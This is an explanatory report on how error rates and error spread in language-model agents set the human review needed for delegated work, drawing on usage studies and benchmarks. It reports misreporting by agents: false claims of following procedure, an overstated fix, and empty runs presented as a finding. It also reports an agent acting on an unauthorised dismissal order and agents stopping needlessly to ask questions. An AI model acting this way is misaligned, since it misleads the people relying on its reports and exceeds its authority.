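# Assistant and autonomous use of language models for delegated work: how error rate and error spread set the oversight needed

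## What separates assistant use of a model from autonomous use?

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes text in response to instructions. Companies now also sell these models as agents, which can use tools to open files, run code, search the web or send email. An agent may take dozens of steps before it reports back to the person who assigned the task. Programmers were among the first to delegate whole tasks this way, followed by lawyers, recruiters, salespeople and financial analysts.

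Delegated work is a task that a person gives to a model while a person or firm stays responsible for the result. In assistant use, the model produces a draft or part of the work, and a person checks, corrects and completes it before anyone uses it. In autonomous use, somebody relies on the model's output, or the model's actions take effect, before a person has checked that particular task. The length of the job doesn't affect this distinction. A two-line reply sent to a customer without anyone reading it is autonomous use, while six hours of work by an agent on its own is still assistant use if a person goes through the result before it is used.

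### One financial brief, several arrangements

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm asks a model to write a one-page client brief comparing three listed companies. The brief has twelve figures, four from each company's annual filing, and a few paragraphs of comparison. The model has the filings, but it takes one company's debt from the previous year's column, which is next to the correct one. This error is a fault, meaning a distinct defect that would make the task's owner send the work back. A missing clause in a contract or a failing test in a program would also be a fault.

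In the simplest kind of assistant use, the model drafts the comparison and fills in the figures. The analyst then checks each number against the three filings, corrects the debt figure and writes the conclusion herself. She can notice the error before the client sees anything, and it takes a few minutes of her time.

Some firms instead have the agent stop for approval before each step, such as opening a filing, running a script to extract a table, or sending an email. This protects well against irreversible actions, such as mailing the brief to the wrong client, but much less against the stale debt figure. The analyst sees a sensible request to run a script that reads a table, and the wrong column appears only in the result. She can catch the error at that point if she looks at the result. If she only clicks "approve", she has supervised the agent's actions without checking the content of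 the brief.

With review of the finished product, the agent goes through the filings alone and writes a complete page, which the analyst reads before it goes out. This is still assistant use. But she finds the error later, when the agent may have already written two paragraphs about how little the company owes, so the repair takes longer. A year-old debt figure looks like any other number, so she won't catch it unless she checks the filing.

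If the firm sends out a hundred such briefs a week and a colleague audits ten at random, the other ninety are autonomous use, because nobody checks them. The colleague can fix the errors she finds in her ten if she audits before the briefs go out, but after that the firm can at best send a correction. The sample is mainly useful for judging the whole batch. Three bad briefs out of ten, for example, would be a good reason to stop and check the rest.

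Finally, the agent may email every brief straight to the client with no check. The client is then the first person who could notice the stale figure, and may already have acted on it. Although the firm is still responsible for the brief, the client bears the loss first, and how much of it passes to the firm depends on the contract and the law.

Engineers devised such scales long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, who define each level by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and can edit the work or take it over at any point. A consultant gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks. An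 approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

These levels describe how the user and the agent interact during the work, not whether anyone checks the result. The analyst could only observe while the agent writes the brief, then verify every line before it goes out. She could also approve forty steps and never read the finished brief. Feng and colleagues recognize this second danger, listing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" among the open problems at the approver level.

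### Error rate, error spread and review burden

The error rate is the share of tasks whose output contains at least one fault. If 20 of the firm's 100 weekly briefs contain a fault, the error rate is 20%, and a brief with one stale number counts the same as a brief with six. Error spread describes how many distinct faults a task contains and how they are distributed across tasks. An escaped fault is one that is still there when somebody uses the work.

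Review burden is the amount of checking, measured in human time or as a share of output, needed to keep escaped faults within a stated limit. It depends heavily on that limit. If the firm accepts at most one wrong figure in a hundred briefs, somebody may have to check all 1,200 figures, which takes 40 hours at two minutes each. If the briefs are background reading for colleagues who will look up anything important themselves, the firm might reasonably check none of them.

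So the error rate alone isn't enough to work out how much oversight is needed. Two batches of a hundred briefs can both have an error rate of 20%, with one wrong figure in each bad brief in the first batch and six in each bad brief in the second. A reviewer who spot-checks three of the twelve figures in a brief will miss a single wrong figure three times in four, but will miss all six only about one time in eleven. The briefs with six errors are therefore easier to catch, but they take more work to repair. Neither the rate nor the spread measures the consequences if the client lends money based on a wrong debt figure.

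### How people divide the work in practice

Most of the large-scale evidence on actual use comes from the companies that sell agents, because they hold the logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sells Claude Code, an agent mainly for programming. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model, rather than the researchers, read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and classified them as planning or execution. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and when the job is finished. Execution decisions settle details such as which files to edit, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

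On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the financial brief, that split would mean the analyst chooses the companies and measures, while the model chooses the table and column. The stale debt figure is an execution mistake, and the model makes about 80% of the execution decisions.

A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and everything Claude did in response. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn, so a user would have to read roughly 10,000 words to check everything it wrote in a typical session. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

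People who seemed to know the subject well let the agent do more between prompts. Sessions that the classifier rated as expert had about 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt, against five actions and 600 words for novices. Novice sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher, after adjustment for the kind and value of the work. Verified success requires both a favourable rating from the classifier and hard evidence, such as passing tests. Some of the link between expertise and success may come from the method, since models rated both from the same transcript.

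The 70/20 split measures who makes the decisions. It doesn't show who checks the work, since a user can plan a whole project and accept the code unread. The researchers could not see what happened after a session, including whether anyone used the code. They also excluded non-interactive use, which they call a substantial share of activity. Autonomous use is probably most common there, so the human share of decisions across all delegated work is likely lower than these averages. Only 13% of the sessions produced analysis or prose, the category that would include a financial brief.

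Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked more directly at supervision and covers late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had passed 40%, and interruptions had risen from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

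The same study sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build their own products on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on minimal ones (87%). Anthropic sees only the traffic that reaches its servers, so some agents that look autonomous may have a person reviewing their work later.

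Approval at each step is no longer the normal setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its paid plans stopped asking users to approve each action from August 14, 2026. Instead, a classifier checks the actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It would still let an outdated debt figure through, because it is built to stop dangerous actions. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, but the gap suggests that people object more when they have something they can judge. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for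 longer, but it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The choice of product also seems to shape how much people delegate. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) compared similar requests across its products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and Cowork apps, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Autonomy still differed when the researchers compared conversations served by the same model. In chat, collaborative use has held steady, at 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land's report on the March edition (Anthropic, 2026). The February sample covered one week, just as Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

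OpenAI's data on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, show people handing over larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long each request in a small sample of individual accounts would take an experienced person. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be estimated at over an hour. This looks like people handing over most of a job and then asking for corrections, which would be assistant use on a larger scale than before.

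In the week before June 11, 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once, whereas 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff had five or more running at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, because its staff know the tools well and face no limits on how much they use them. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, one reason programming moved first is that tests make the output easier to verify. Much other office work has no clear criteria for checking it.

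Anthropic's staff are an equally unusual group, but their experience shows how the review burden grows as agents multiply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Agents now spend a lot of time waiting for people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

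## How often is a model's work wholly right, and how many faults remain when it is not?

Companies rarely publish fault counts from their own work, so most of the evidence on error rate and error spread comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to several models and grade in the same way. In benchmarks of professional work, an expert usually writes a rubric for each task, listing the separate criteria that good output should meet. A person, another model or a short program then marks each criterion as met or failed.

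A rubric for the financial brief might have thirteen criteria, one for each of the twelve figures and one for a sound comparison of the companies. The draft with the stale debt figure meets twelve of them, so its criterion score is 92%, but it fails under strict grading. The strict pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every required criterion. It is roughly 100% minus the error rate, as long as the rubric covers everything the task's owner would object to. The criterion score gives a better idea of how much is wrong with a typical piece of work.

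### From single criteria to whole tasks

Suppose a model meets each of the thirteen criteria 95% of the time, and its failures are independent. Its chance of meeting all thirteen is 0.95 to the power of 13, or about 51%, so about half of its briefs would fail at least one criterion despite the high success rate on each. At 99% per criterion, the chance of meeting all thirteen is about 88%, and at 90% it is about 25%.

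In practice, failures are rarely independent. A hundred briefs contain 1,300 criteria, so a criterion score of 95% means 65 failures. The strict pass rate depends on how those failures are spread across the briefs.

| How the failures fall across briefs | Strict pass rate at a 95% criterion score | Strict pass rate at a 99% criterion score |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per brief | 35% | 87% |
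| Independently | 51% | 88% |
| All in a few briefs that fail every criterion | 95% | 99% |

If a model's strict pass rate is well above the rate its criterion score would predict if failures were independent, its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, with more faults in each. A pass rate below the predicted one would mean the model tends to fail one criterion per task.

Faults can cluster because some tasks are harder than others, or because one mistake can make the work fail several criteria. For example, a model that opens the wrong company's filing might get four of twelve figures wrong, but a reviewer who notices the cause can fix them together.

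### Near-misses in HANDBOOK.md

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that shows this spread most directly. It comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and it tests how well agents follow company policy. Each of the 65 tasks puts an agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and other services, and gives it a short request, such as handling the day's unread emails. The rules that decide the task are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and no two tasks share the same rules. Programs check the final state of the files and services against an average of 12.7 criteria per task. About 28% of the criteria cover things the agent must not do.

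Panavas and colleagues report a strict pass rate and a looser one that also passes attempts that failed exactly one criterion. The difference between the two rates is the share of attempts that failed only one. Suppose two models both have a strict pass rate of 20%, but the looser rate is 60% for one and 22% for the other. Of the attempts that did not pass strictly, half of the first model's failed a single criterion, while nearly all of the second's failed two or more.

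The table gives the top of the July 2026 leaderboard, where every configuration tried each task four times. The looser rates are approximate and come from the June release. The last column gives a hypothetical looser rate, calculated for a model with the same strict rate by assuming independent failures on thirteen criteria.

| Model and reasoning setting | Strict pass rate | At most one failed criterion | Same, if failures were independent |
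|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 36.2% | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 23.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 21.9% | 46% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 32% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 41% | 52% |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 15.8% | | |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 13.5% | | |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7% | | |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 11.9% | | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) | 11.2% | | |

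GPT-5.5 also scored 21.5% at its higher reasoning setting, and the other 17 configurations passed between 0.8% and 10.4% of attempts. These rates are low, but a model that met each of thirteen independent criteria about 92% of the time would meet all thirteen in only about 36% of attempts.

All three models with a looser rate had fewer near-misses than independence predicts, so their failures cluster within attempts, though to very different degrees. Roughly 31% of the failed attempts by Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting missed by a single criterion, compared with about 13% of GPT-5.5's, even though the two have almost the same error rate, about 78%. Someone choosing between them on the strict rate alone would overlook this difference.

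The calculation is rough because the rubrics range from 3 to 27 criteria and tasks differ in difficulty, which would produce some clustering on its own. But Panavas and colleagues also read failed attempts, which show how one bad decision can fail many criteria. In one task, a vice president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately, although the handbook lets only two other named people authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay, announced the departure on Slack and updated the staff list. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash asked an insurer to approve a drug without opening the lab result, which was one day too old. It failed every criterion about forbidden actions in that task, yet reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly all the failed attempts ended with a similarly confident statement.

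Panavas and colleagues don't think work that fails only one criterion deserves much credit. They argue that the failed criterion is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, and that a firm that tolerates one broken control per job has largely given up on controls. That seems right in autonomous use, where an email to an insurer, for example, will have gone out before anyone checks it. If a person reviews the work before anything takes effect, a missing approval may be quick to fix, provided the reviewer notices it.

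These results are already several models old. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the current ceiling is probably higher than 36%.

### Giving serious faults more weight

Counting criteria treats a wrong debt figure and a clumsy sentence as equal. One way round this is a gate, meaning a set of mandatory criteria that an attempt must meet to score anything at all. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, used one for 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is the wrong one. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" criteria and five "ideal" ones. An attempt that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

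0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met).

One task is to write a performance improvement plan for an engineer who has driven colleagues to resign. The files also show that he sued a former employer for wrongful termination and that he alone understands three critical systems. A conventional plan would include goals that depend on his colleagues, such as taking part in code reviews, so he could later argue in court that they had refused to cooperate. All the leading models Maloo tested wrote the conventional plan and scored zero.

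Of the 16 models, which were current in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the gate most often, on 27.9% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 on 21.1%. On the tasks they passed, the two averaged 82.6% and 84.1%, which means they earned a little over 70% of the credit available for the optional criteria. Even the attempts that passed therefore left a fair amount for a senior colleague to add.

The attempts that scored zero still met about half of the optional criteria. Without the gate, they would have earned roughly 0.30 for that alone, plus something for any mandatory criteria they met. A reader who saw only an average would not know that the plan was dangerous to use. But the gate's usefulness depends on which criteria are mandatory, and Maloo made the final selection himself from criteria that several models had drafted. He also published the best of three runs for each model, which slightly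 inflates the results.

Which tasks a model fails depends partly on the model. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both passed only 31.7% of the tasks that at least one of them passed. If the clustering came entirely from a few very hard tasks, their passes should have overlapped much more.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) takes a more graduated approach to 60 software tasks written by senior engineers, rating almost every criterion by severity. A crux criterion is the point of the task. Missing a critical criterion makes the work unacceptable, missing a major one may do so, and missing a minor one rarely does. In the scoring, though, only missing a crux or critical criterion can make an attempt fail. These make up 374 of the 1,287 criteria, or about six per task, so an attempt can pass with several major faults. The pass rates therefore measure how often work has no crux or critical fault,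 which is a more lenient standard than having no fault at all.

On the leaderboard of November 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. With only 60 tasks, those differences are small enough to be chance. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed 31–34%, and the other 13 models passed 9–19%. The 20-point gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance, even on the most cautious estimate.

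More than half of the criteria that can fail an attempt don't concern whether the code works. In one task, the user wanted trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by claiming that it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the real data. Heiner and colleagues defend this strictness by comparing the model's report to a coworker's, where one overstated claim makes the reader doubt everything else. The rule is reasonable for work that nobody will check. An engineer who planned to review the code anyway might prefer Opus's larger repair and delete the overstated claim.

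Strict rates also depend on the grader getting every verdict right. In a check on five tasks, two software engineers agreed on 85% of individual criteria, and three candidate grading models did about as well as the second engineer. If disagreements were independent, the two engineers would agree on all six decisive criteria for an attempt only 38% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because disagreements tend to concentrate on a few ambiguous criteria. But reviewers of the same work will sometimes disagree about whether it has any faults, and disagreement on one criterion can reverse a strict result.

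### When a high score means little

Partial credit is hardest to justify when the answer must be a complete list. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 questions that professionals might ask a colleague about a spreadsheet, with 791 criteria for grading the answers. In 39 of the tasks, the rubric requires every item in a set and forbids any others. One question asks which codes in a health dataset capture patients who have been housebound for over four weeks or have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes, along with the right arthritis fields. Every code it gave was right, and it met four of the seven criteria, but anyone who used the list would unknowingly leave out the patients recorded under the other five codes.

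About a third of the criteria in GDP.xlsx only forbid a particular error, or apply only if the answer includes a certain item. A blank page would meet these criteria, but it would pass no task under strict grading. In the September 2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 29.1%. The median of the 20 configurations was 19.3%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more practical test, giving models its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had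 submitted it.

The models may also have earned their 65% on the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty runs as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone could mark the experiment, the analysis and the write-up as complete even though the main conclusion is false.

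The average score rose in the November round, but still none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A model can have a high average and still get few tasks wholly right. If a rubric had ten items and a model met each one 82% of the time independently, only about one task in seven would be wholly right.

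Epoch's results also depend on which tasks it includes and what standard it applies. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that models can do raises the share they fail. When the standard was the level Epoch expects of a contractor, two Claude models met it in November at analysing a data centre.

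Strict grading has the opposite weakness, since it gives a nearly finished job the same zero as an empty file. Opus 4.8 missed just one criterion in about a quarter of all its attempts on HANDBOOK.md. That is useful to know for a person who intends to complete the work anyway, but the strict rate doesn't show it.

A pass threshold is a possible compromise because it allows small defects. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 11 long professional projects, such as the due diligence for a loan, and splits them into 150 subtasks, each of which passes at 90 points out of 100. The best system, using Claude Opus 5, passed half of the subtasks, and the other six systems passed at most 36%. However, a score of 90 doesn't show whether the work lost ten points for its layout or for a wrong interest rate.

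The scoring rules can affect how many failures look partial. Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, built a simulated company in which an agent must find an employee's outstanding tasks in mail, chats and files, then carry them out. They ran the agent with 17 models, three times each, on the same 120 tasks. Across these runs, the models found and executed 4,943 tasks, and 49.8% earned full credit. Of the 2,483 failures, 1,351 (54%) earned partial credit.

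Only 57 of the 120 tasks, mostly document tasks, could earn partial credit, so that result may not mean that about half the failures were salvageable. Most of the other tasks, including every change to a business system, were scored one or zero, so an agent that updated four customer records correctly and one wrongly got zero. On the document tasks, 20% of the score was for reading the right records. GPT-5.4-mini changed nothing on one task but earned 0.27 by pointing to an old reply as proof that the work was done.

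The 49.8% also leaves out 907 cases in which a model never noticed the task. If those count as failures, the share of work done completely right falls to about 42%. A reviewer who reads only the agent's output has no reason to look for a task it missed.

### How much the kind of work matters

A model's error rate varies with the work and with how it is graded. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1% of attempts on sudo L7 and 30.3% on GDP.xlsx, while its execution score in AutoBuddy, which includes partial credit, averaged 74%. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, it scored 73.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting.

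How the tasks were selected probably explains much of the rest. The professionals who wrote the tasks for GDP.xlsx and sudo L7 each started from a point where a leading model had failed. This is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but a model that passes 30% of these tasks should succeed more often, perhaps much more often, on an ordinary week's spreadsheets.

AutoBuddy allows a cleaner comparison of task types because the same agents worked in the same company. Headcount reviews were the most reliable, with 69.6% earning full credit. In business systems, the most common failure was stopping to ask, which ended 28.9% of attempts. When agents dealt with colleagues, they misdirected messages in 20.7% of attempts, for example by leaving out recipients or sending a chat message instead of an email. In research tasks, the main problem was wrong or incomplete content, at 27.8%.

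Some of these failures would harm a user much more than others. An agent that stops to ask a question leaves the task undone, but the user can see this and resolve it with a short answer. A document shared with the wrong people is harder to notice and may be impossible to take back. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask, or reported that it couldn't continue, in 41.0% of its executions, against 7.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it looks much worse as an autonomous agent. Some of the gap would disappear if a person were available to answer, although Chen and colleagues point out that the questions were often unnecessary, since other models finished the same tasks without asking.

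Whole freelance projects have produced some of the lowest scores. A reader who commented on the article by Hong and colleagues quoted results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent had automated 2.5% of them and GPT-5 1.7%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The breakdown of failures may be less dated. Work below a professional standard made up 45.6% of them, and incomplete or malformed files 35.7%. A client could spot many of the malformed files at once, but recognising poor work in a complete file takes somebody who knows the field.

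Figures from inside a company can cover real work rather than artificial tasks, but they have other problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research work without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so they probably left out some that they expected the agents to fail.

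The differences between types of work were larger than the gains over those seven months. OpenAI put success at 79% for monitoring a model's training for signs of trouble and at 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. A team that used one average success rate for both would spend too much time checking the monitoring and too little checking the serving code.

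## Do faults accumulate over a long piece of delegated work?

Most benchmarks grade one finished piece of work, but people often give a model the same document many times. A treasurer might ask it to sort a ledger in March, convert the amounts to euros in April and split the file by project in May. An amount the model gets wrong in April will still be wrong in May unless somebody notices, and by then other figures may depend on it.

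In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville released DELEGATE-52, probably the most detailed test of whether faults accumulate over long delegated work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), they had 19 models edit the same documents 20 times in a row and measured how much of the content survived. Even the three best models lost about a quarter of it on average.

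### How DELEGATE-52 works

The benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, Python programs, recipes and music notation. It has 310 work environments, about six for each kind. Each contains a real document from the web, five to ten editing tasks, and several related files that the tasks don't require. The documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. A token is a fragment of text, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.

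Grading edits with a program normally requires somebody to write out the correct result of each one first. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that another edit can undo. One environment contains the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is first told to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no record of the first, it is given those files and told to merge them back into one ledger in date order. Perfect work on both edits would reproduce the original content, so any difference counts as damage.

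Each pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, is a round trip. The next round trip starts from whatever the last one left, including any damage. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier ones.

Each kind of document has its own program for the comparison, and only changes in meaning lower the score. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't.

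A model that changed nothing would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify about 12,400 individual edits to check whether the models had attempted them. It classified 94% as at least partly attempted. About 17% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. The method also doesn't measure the quality of the first edit in a pair, so a clumsy split that merges back cleanly gets a perfect score.

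### What the models lost

The table shows six of the 19 models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the document's score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 | Share of loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
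| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A short test would have predicted some of these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead.

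Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain where most models (17 of 19) met this threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models probably did better on Python partly because developers can train them on code with automatic tests, which few other kinds of document have. Models also did somewhat better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose.

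Scores fell further for longer documents. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4 on five domains, documents of 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 after 20 interactions, while documents of 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. The gap was about seven points after two interactions. The effect of the irrelevant files also grew with more interactions. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after 20.

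Giving models tools made their results slightly worse. Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with a basic harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Final scores fell by about six points on average, and by three for GPT-5.4. This is surprising because a model that can run code can move a ledger entry from one file to another without retyping it, and so ought to do less damage. But the models often retyped the files anyway. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. The tools also gave the models two to five times as much text to read.

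### Most of the damage comes from a few large failures

The average loss of 25% was spread unevenly across documents. About 62% of Gemini's runs never had a critical failure, while the other 38% lost roughly 50 points each to critical failures, before counting anything they regained in later rounds. If Gemini edited a hundred ledgers this way, most would come back in fairly good order and about 38 would have serious damage. IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* misread the average as meaning that the models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

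Critical failures account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The remaining small losses add up to 3 to 8 points per run, and the best models do little better on these than the worst. The best models' advantage is that they have fewer critical failures.

Models that have fewer critical failures also have them later. Among the runs that eventually had a critical failure, 17% of Gemini's had one in the first round trip, compared with 80% of GPT-4o's. This is partly because a model with a low risk in every round will usually go longer before its first failure.

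The kind of damage also differs between models. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. Suppose a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 180 and a score of 75 out of 100. The missing entries account for 10 of the lost points, and the other 15 come from entries that are present but wrong. Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

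The count misses cases where a model drops one entry and invents another, so it probably understates deletion. When Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures instead, deletion made up 28% of failures for Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a much smaller difference than the count showed, though in the same direction.

Altered content is harder to notice than missing content because the document still looks right. A ledger that has lost 20 entries is shorter, and its total has probably changed. If the model has moved a payment to the wrong category, the length and total stay the same. A word count, which one practitioner recommended to IT Brew for documents that shouldn't change, would catch the missing entries but not the misfiled payment.

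Models also have trouble judging how well a document has been preserved. GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the benchmark's own scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking. On documents close to their original length, the correlation fell to 0.47. These figures don't measure how often people notice such changes, which matters a great deal for assistant use.

### Does the risk fall as the work goes on?

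Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of runs by interaction 2, which is one round trip. If the risk stayed the same for each round trip, about 49% of runs (1 − 0.935^10) would have had a critical failure by interaction 20. The observed figure was 38.1%, and the gap between the expected and observed figures was larger for GPT-5.4.

| Interactions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, if risk were constant | Gemini 3.1 Pro, observed | GPT-5.4, if risk were constant | GPT-5.4, observed |
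|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 18% | 16.4% | 36% | 30.1% |
| 12 | 33% | 32.1% | 59% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 49% | 38.1% | 78% | 55.2% |

Unequal difficulty could produce the same pattern even if the model doesn't get more careful as it goes along. Suppose half the documents never fail and the other half have a 13% risk of critical failure in every round trip. The average risk starts at 6.5%, then falls because the fragile documents fail early, leaving a growing share of robust ones among the runs that are still clean. By interaction 20, about 38% of runs would have had a critical failure, almost exactly Gemini's figure.

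This can't fully explain Gemini's results, though. The same mixture would give 28% by interaction 12, but Gemini was already at 32.1%. Its risk held at about 6% per round trip until then, and later dropped to about 2%. GPT-5.4 did fall below the constant-risk line early, as expected if difficulty is unequal.

The most obvious reason for the late drop in losses is that the edits repeat. An environment with six tasks starts repeating them at interaction 13, and a ledger that has survived one split and merge will probably survive the next. To test this, Laban and colleagues repeated a single edit for all ten round trips, and GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. They expect that ten different tasks per document would have caused greater losses than the main experiment found.

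Chance may also explain some of Gemini's gap. If the model tried each environment once, the 6.5% comes from only about 20 failed runs. A true risk of 5% would give about 40% by interaction 20, close to what happened. GPT-5.4's gap is too large to explain this way.

Damage keeps accumulating even when tasks are repeated. Laban and colleagues extended some runs to 100 interactions, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60. The losses slowed in the second half but never levelled off.

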